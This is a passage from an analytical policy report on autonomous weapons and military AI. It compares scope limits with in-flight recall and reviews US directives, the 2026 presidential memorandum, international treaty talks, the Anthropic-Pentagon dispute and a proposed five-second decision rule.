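Identical weapons usually run identical software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. Scharre cites the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when a problem that testers had missed caused a total computer failure in eight aircraft as they crossed the International Date Line. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

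Testing cannot remove every such fault. Scharre reports that rigorous testing has in some cases cut software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could be sure which ones.

Suppose a missile has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong object. The table compares one missile, 100 missiles that fail independently, and 100 missiles that share a fault with a 5% chance of affecting all of them.

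| | 1 missile | 100 missiles, independent failures | 100 missiles, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 95% | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that every missile attacks the wrong object | 5% | Practically zero | 5% |

Two groups of 100 missiles can have the same average number of failures even if one group has a shared fault that creates a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. Very tight limits on each missile could leave that chance unchanged, because the limits apply to one missile at a time.

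Suppose the shared fault occurs and the missiles hit one by one, 30 seconds apart. Staff need ten minutes after the first wrong hit to understand what has happened and get an order to the missiles still in the air. By then 20 have hit the wrong objects, and the order can stop up to 80 of the 100 missiles. The ability to recall doesn't help if all 100 arrive within ten minutes of the first hit. It also doesn't help with a single missile, because people learn about the fault only when the missile hits.

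A commander whose missiles have no data link could do better still by firing one, checking what it hit and then firing the rest. That would limit the damage to one wrong attack, but it would give the enemy time to move or hide.

Scharre says the Patriot's operators did something similar in 2003. They regained control of the system quickly and stopped it from firing again, although they didn't save the Tornado or the F-18. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and a Pentagon advisory board put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake per encounter, one million encounters would produce 100 mistakes.

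Stock exchanges deal with fast, repeated errors with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre notes that no referee can call time out in a war, so armed forces would have to build their own circuit breakers. They might let a group of drones make five attacks, then require it to stop until a person has checked the results. This limit, set in advance, would partly replace recall. But the drones would have to share a count of their attacks, and jamming could prevent that. Giving each drone its own small allowance would avoid this problem, but 100 drones allowed one attack each could still make 100 mistakes.

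### When the software only gives advice

Systems with looser limits do not necessarily need more recall. Advisory software such as a planning assistant can produce almost anything, yet an officer can already reject any of its proposals, but has no reason to examine them closely.

Wood considers some advisory systems more hazardous than autonomous weapons for this reason. He calls a system "will-extending" if a person decides what to do and uses the machine to do it, and "will-offloading" if the person defers to the machine's judgement. A crew that sends an anti-tank weapon into one square of the map has to think beforehand about tanks, bulldozers and bystanders. An analyst given a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first, which is likely to influence everything the analyst thinks afterwards.

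Wood anticipates the reply that a senior officer who sets the parameters of an advisory system does much the same thing as a crew that programs a weapon. He sees a difference in kind, because the crew knows it will lose control of the weapon and must plan the whole engagement. This is too generous to crews, since a tired crew can accept a weapon's default settings without thinking. A careful analyst using an advisory system can also form an opinion before looking at the system's list. Wood acknowledges that good design and training can keep the use of an advisory system from becoming will-offloading, so the distinction seems to depend more on how people use a system than on what kind it is.

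The two kinds of system can also be connected. If software proposes the area, time and target profile for an autonomous weapon, and an officer approves them after a brief look, the weapon has tight limits that no person has carefully considered. Wood's case for control before launch is then much weaker.

A paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons. For advisory software, having analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's output would probably help more than giving them another button for rejecting it.

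### What a recall channel costs

If a weapon accepts orders in flight, an enemy can jam the channel that carries them or *spoof* it, which means sending false orders that the weapon accepts as genuine. Scharre mentions two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

Cutting the link to a weapon lowers the chance of a successful attack on its software but raises the damage that such an attack could do. Harmful software can still get in during maintenance, for instance from a USB stick, and without a link the owner has no way to regain control. Scharre calls it a "strange choice" to opt for full autonomy because of fears about hacking.

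Designers can reduce the danger by limiting what the channel accepts. If a missile accepts new coordinates, a successful spoofer might be able to send it towards friendly troops. If it accepts only an order to disarm, the spoofer can save the target but can't choose another one. However, the owner can't divert the missile to a better target either.

Radio signals can also reveal where a weapon is. A missile that only receives signals doesn't reveal its position, but it can't confirm that it has received an order or send back the pictures that might show why a recall is necessary. A stop order is much easier to send than live video, because it can be a few dozen bits long while video needs a continuous stream of data. Scharre expects capable armed forces to have some jam-resistant communication even in contested areas, although with limited range and capacity. They may often be able to send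 a stop order to a weapon that can't send them video, but then someone else, perhaps the crew of a nearby aircraft, would have to notice the problem.

### Nuclear missiles that nobody can call back

A ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead is tightly bounded, since people choose its target in advance and it flies there directly. By the argument's logic, it should need little recall. But the benefit of recall depends on how much harm it would prevent as well as how often people would need it:

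expected lives saved per launch = chance that recall is needed × chance that it works in time × lives at stake

If 1 in 1,000 conventional missiles needs recalling, recall works half the time, and four lives are at stake, the ability to recall saves an expected 0.002 lives per launch. If a nuclear missile needs recalling only once in a million launches but 500,000 lives are at stake, the same success rate saves an expected 0.25 lives per launch, or 125 times as many. All these numbers are invented, but the nuclear case would remain important even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

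Limits on a missile's target also give no protection if the launch itself is a mistake. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed a way to destroy missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Safety officers could already destroy missiles that went off course during tests, but nobody could do this to a nuclear-armed missile. Frankel considered this odd, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident.

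In Frankel's scheme, satellites and sensors near the silos detect a launch and alert a control centre. If the people with authority to launch have not ordered it, they send a destruct code by satellite. The missile's owner also tells the target country what has happened and where to look. He calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be powerful enough. The main costs would be the satellites and changes to the warheads.

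Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the target country would still see a missile approaching and might retaliate. An ordinary explosion might not convince that country that the warhead had been destroyed, because the owner could fake one. Frankel suggested that the warhead could destroy itself in a very small nuclear explosion far above the Earth, which the target country could confirm by detecting the X-rays.

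Military commanders had long worried that an enemy could use a recall or self-destruct system. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an article on a company website, quotes a warning from General Thomas Power, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, that such a mechanism would let agents with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. The article also quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says the Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. The safeguard itself would then be a fault shared by all the missiles.

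Frankel's proposal deals with this danger in several ways:

- The destruct code is a random 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile allows 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about a 1 in 43 million chance of success.
- Missile crews change the codes regularly and encrypt each new one before sending it to the control centre.
- Different centres hold different codes, or parts of the same code, so that a spy in one place can't disable the whole force.
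- After a launch that leaders have definitely ordered, they can send a separate code that permanently switches off the destruct receiver.

The protection against guessing is convincing. Espionage is harder to rule out, as Frankel admits, but the option of switching off the receiver answers much of Power's objection well. An enemy who stole the switch-off code could only take away the owner's ability to recall a missile, which would not protect the enemy's own cities. The switch-off order still has to reach every missile before an enemy with a stolen destruct code can use it. Leaders could avoid this problem by sending the order before launch, once their decision was final.

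Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were extremely uncomfortable with remote destruction, mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. Electronic locks that prevent launch bothered them even more, and some preferred remote destruction if they had to accept one of the two. But a lock is much cheaper and stops an unauthorised missile before it flies, so it would be the better safeguard if navies could have only one.

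The ability to recall a missile may also make leaders more willing to launch it. Under a launch-on-warning policy, they would have only minutes to decide whether an attack was real before firing back. With remote destruction, they could launch first and use about 20 minutes of flight time to check. Frankel thought this would make the policy a more credible deterrent. He acknowledged that a president might use it to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but considered that unlikely given the previous forty years. The risk seems more serious than he allows, since recall can fail. With ten missiles, as with ten drones, a 99% chance that recall works on each one leaves about a 10% chance that it fails on at least one, if failures are independent. The crew of a conventional weapon could also be tempted, though less strongly, to fire at a doubtful target because they expect to be able to call off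 the attack.

### Limits and recall together

The table sorts systems by how tightly people have limited them and by whether recall is usable. Recall counts as usable if someone would normally have enough information, enough time and a command the system accepts. A dagger (†) marks systems for which large numbers would change the verdict, and a double dagger (‡) marks one for which the severity of a mistake changes it.

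| Scope limits | Little or no usable recall | Usable recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly bounded | Homing missile fired at one ship: limits are enough for a short flight in open water †. Nuclear ballistic missile: limits are not enough, however precise ‡ | Block IV Tomahawk: recall is worth having because the flight can last over an hour. Early Switchblade 600: recall is a useful extra check until the final dive |
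| Loosely bounded | Harpy without supervision: limits become weak over hours of searching. V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it: neither safeguard seems adequate | Harop: recall makes up for loose limits while an operator watches each attack †. Patriot in automatic mode: operators can prevent further launches, but may be too late to stop the first |
| Unbounded | Full mission autonomy without a data link: neither safeguard is adequate | AI planning assistant: refusal is easy, but it protects people only if officers check the proposals † |

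## What military policy and international proposals require

Governments can regulate military AI by requiring people to set scope limits before an attack, by requiring a way to stop an attack, or both. The most detailed rules in force are American and deal mainly with scope limits. International proposals place more emphasis on the ability to stop an attack, but none is binding yet.

### Time, area and deactivation in Directive 3000.09

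The Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a drone locks on to a lorry inside its permitted box and follows it over the edge. If the commander meant the box as a firm limit, the drone has to break off or ask for permission to continue. Asking requires a data link, so a drone without one has to break off. This limit works without a person noticing the breach, which makes it useful under jamming. But it covers only problems that software can measure, such as crossing a line on a map or running out of time, so a bus parking beside the lorry inside the box would not trigger it.

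The directive's clause requires commanders to set limits on time and area but doesn't set a maximum for either. A commander who intends a nine-hour search of a whole district complies as long as the weapon stays within the nine hours and the district.

The directive's provisions on recall are less specific. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and clear feedback on the system's status. The directive also repeats the department's 2020 AI principles, under which AI capabilities must include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

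Read literally, that principle would rule out a missile with a machine-learned seeker and no data link, because nobody can disengage it in flight. Yet the directive accepts fire-and-forget munitions. The two are consistent only if the principle is read more loosely, so that a missile meets it when the missile can end its own attack or when crews can stop firing the remaining missiles.

The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that had lost contact from attacking targets an operator hadn't already selected. The current definitions lead to much the same result, since a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode normally needs approval from senior officials. Neither rule makes a weapon abandon a target that someone selected before the link failed, so designers may still choose the "continue"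 setting.

The senior approval is a kind of scope limit. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures later differ substantially from what they approved, the weapon needs a new review. For example, a missile approved for use against warships in open water would need a new review before crews could fire it at lorries in a town.

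Some defensive weapons don't need this approval. The main exemption covers weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire only at objects, not people, and an operator supervises them. By definition, supervision includes the ability to intervene, so recall is a condition of the exemption. Under the directive, a narrow purpose and a working stop control in effect replace senior officials' review. The Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason to ask whether the crew could really use that control.

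The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Separate rules cover mines, but they are a large omission with respect to recall, because a mine can wait for weeks with nobody able to reach it.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. That is a fair criticism from a group that wants some of these weapons banned, since the directive regulates how officials approve weapons and how engineers design and test them but bans no category outright.

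### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The firm says the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text of the directive by early December 2026. It could have changed the directive without publishing the new text, but since 2023 the law has required the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and to explain it.

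The Pentagon has moved faster on organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The command could therefore take shape before anyone outside the government knows which rules its weapons will follow.

The presidential memorandum suggests what the update might contain. It says that all AI the national security agencies adopt should be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This comes close to requiring recall, but corrective action could mean turning a missile away or fixing its software the following week. If the Pentagon copies the definition into the directive, it will have to specify which of these a weapon without a data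 link must allow.

Just Security would also like the update to settle how narrow a "specific target group" has to be and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong in the categories. The answer on target groups would determine whether a swarm may chase the scattered tanks without counting as an autonomous weapon.

### The Political Declaration and the Red Cross

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. It calls for safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways. It mentions disengaging or deactivating the system only as an example, so a state could follow the declaration by responding in another way. It also calls for military AI to have well-defined uses,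 which is a loose limit on scope. The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area, scale and situations of use. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

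The proposal would probably cover an anti-ship missile that picks one of several ships matching a description, but probably not a missile locked on to one ship, because a person selected that ship. Without a data link, a missile that picks its own target would have difficulty meeting the requirement for timely deactivation. The ban on targeting people would also affect the 14 types of loitering munition with profiles for attacking people, if crews let them attack without approval.

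### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In a 2023 report, its group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operation. A draft that the group's chair circulated in 2025 supplemented these scope limits with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that could include recall but doesn't clearly require it.

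The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

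Many more states wanted a stronger mandate than opposed it. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported making binding rules fairly quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

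The need for consensus will probably affect what the instrument says about recall. Many armed forces own missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and they are unlikely to accept a text that requires recall for every weapon. They would more easily accept limits on time and area, which their commanders already set. The experts could still agree to require recall for weapons that spend a long time searching for targets, where it protects civilians most.

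### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to restrict autonomous weapons through its terms of use while diplomats debated treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reports later linked Anthropic's model, Claude, to the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses and try to limit them.

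The Pentagon then reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to change its policies for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

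The government's case is about who decides. According to the June memorandum, no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. A commander has good reason to want this, because a supplier that withdraws its software during an operation could get soldiers killed. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also strong, because no one can establish much about a language model's errors in advance. The two arguments are compatible, since a government could insist on making the decision itself and still decide that the models aren't ready.

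On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months to move away from its products. Anthropic challenged these measures in two federal courts on 9 March. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 21 April that this denial undid the injunction, which would mean the measures were back in force in late April. Neither court had by then finally ruled on whether they were lawful.

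The June memorandum added a general rule requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. In its introduction to an assessment of the memorandum by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people see this rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

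How much Anthropic's restriction would have prevented depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The table gives two readings.

| Use of the AI model | "Fully autonomous" means that the weapon selects targets and no operator supervises it | "Fully autonomous" means that nobody can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| In a homing missile without a data link, fired at one chosen ship | Allowed, because a person selected the ship | Forbidden |
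| In a missile defence system in automatic mode | Allowed, if an operator can halt it | Allowed, if an operator can halt it |
| In an intelligence cell that proposes targets | Allowed | Allowed |

The first reading is closer to the Pentagon's categories. Under a stricter reading, any weapon that selects its own targets is fully autonomous, so the missile defence system would also be forbidden. The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" would allow all three uses if each attack was lawful.

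Under each of these readings, the restriction does not affect the intelligence cell, where the armed forces were using Claude. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The autonomous-weapons part of the dispute was therefore about a possible future use, while Maven was already helping staff produce targets in Iran.

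The memorandum's ban on outside control also means that if Anthropic or another supplier discovered a dangerous fault in a model the armed forces were using, it could warn the government but not switch the model off. Keeping the off switch within the chain of command makes sense only if someone there can assess such a warning quickly.

### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would not cover defensive systems that must act without delay. The group describes five seconds as the low end of the time a person needs to exercise judgement, and says that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

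The rule would protect an opportunity to refuse an attack. It wouldn't limit what a weapon may attack, or where. It also wouldn't require recall, because the five seconds come before the attack begins.

It isn't entirely clear what happens when the operator's time to respond runs out. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to become the norm, which suggests that the weapon would wait for approval. But it also describes the window as a chance to intervene if the machine is wrong, which suggests that the weapon would fire unless the operator stopped it. If the operator is looking at another screen, the weapon would fire under the second reading but not the first.

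A five-second window looks too short even by the group's own figures. The group says that people's understanding of a scene keeps improving for up to about seven seconds. It also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because the operator can't take in a recommendation and override it. In Cummings's missile simulation, some operators were still answering chat messages ten seconds after an urgent alert, so a five-second window would have closed before they looked.

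More time might not be enough either. The group says the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry put it at about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired at a friendly aircraft.

The objection is that a five-second wait may be too long for defence. Suppose a ship's gun can hit an incoming missile only within the last 2 kilometres, and the missile flies at 265 metres per second. The missile covers that distance in about 7.5 seconds. After a five-second wait, it would be 675 metres away, and the gun would have about 2.5 seconds to destroy it.

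That calculation counts time from when the missile comes within range of the gun. If the ship's radar is 30 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar could in principle detect it about 32 kilometres away, two minutes before impact. If the five seconds began at detection, they would end long before the gun could fire. There is much less time for a delay when a faster missile appears late from behind a coast, or when twenty missiles arrive together and one operator has to look at each.

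The exclusion for time-critical defence deals with those cases, but it would probably also cover the Patriot. The rule might therefore not have applied to either of the two friendly-fire incidents of 2003, which are among the group's main evidence. Congress could limit the exclusion to moments when there really is no time, instead of excluding a whole type of weapon.

The rule wouldn't affect a homing missile fired at one chosen ship, because that isn't an autonomous engagement and the crew has normally taken much longer than five seconds anyway. It would mainly affect loitering munitions. A munition with a data link could circle while the operator looked at the target, but without a link the operator couldn't have those five seconds, so every autonomous attack would need a waiver. In a war with heavy jamming, commanders might ask for so many waivers that they became normal practice.

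The group's second proposal has received less attention here but may do more good. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract for an AI system, the supplier would have to document the training data, the known failures and the conditions in which the system should not be used. A commander could set scope limits directly from that document, for instance by keeping a drone tested only in deserts out of forests.

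### Rules that reach advisory software

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it has little effect on an intelligence cell. Software that can send a firing order to a weapon might count as part of that weapon, but a chatbot that drafts an assessment would not. The table compares the rules on this point and on the two kinds of control.

| Rule or proposal | Scope limits | Recall | Advisory software |
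|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but commanders decide how tight | Partly: the weapon must stop or ask if it can't keep to its limits, and operators need ways to deactivate it | Not covered |
| June 2026 memorandum | None specified | "Corrective action as needed" | Covered |
| Political Declaration, non-binding | Well-defined uses | One example of a safeguard | Covered |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes, with two bans | Yes | Not covered |
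| Treaty talks, due to report by 2028 | Yes, in the experts' 2023 report | Undecided | Not covered in the 2025 draft |
| Anthropic's restriction | Two forbidden uses | No | Covered for mass surveillance, but not for proposing targets |
| Five-second minimum | No | No, only a chance to refuse | Not covered, although the proposed certification would apply |

US targeting doctrine applies to people who choose and approve targets, whatever software they use, but the Pentagon's April 2026 revision isn't public. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the revision warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It also says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does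 not select or strike targets autonomously, which describes current practice but doesn't prevent it from changing.

The rules that cover advisory software are also the least specific. An analysis cell can meet a requirement to deactivate a system by closing the program, but that doesn't withdraw an assessment that 39 people have already received. A more useful rule would require staff to label claims that came from AI, which nobody did in the case of the Chinese ship, and to record everyone who relied on those claims.

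The closest existing provision is another of the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which calls for data sources and methods that staff can audit. A commander could use it to justify such labels today. It would not have covered the wrong entry for the school in Minab, because it applies only to AI, and people wrote that entry and kept it in an ordinary database.
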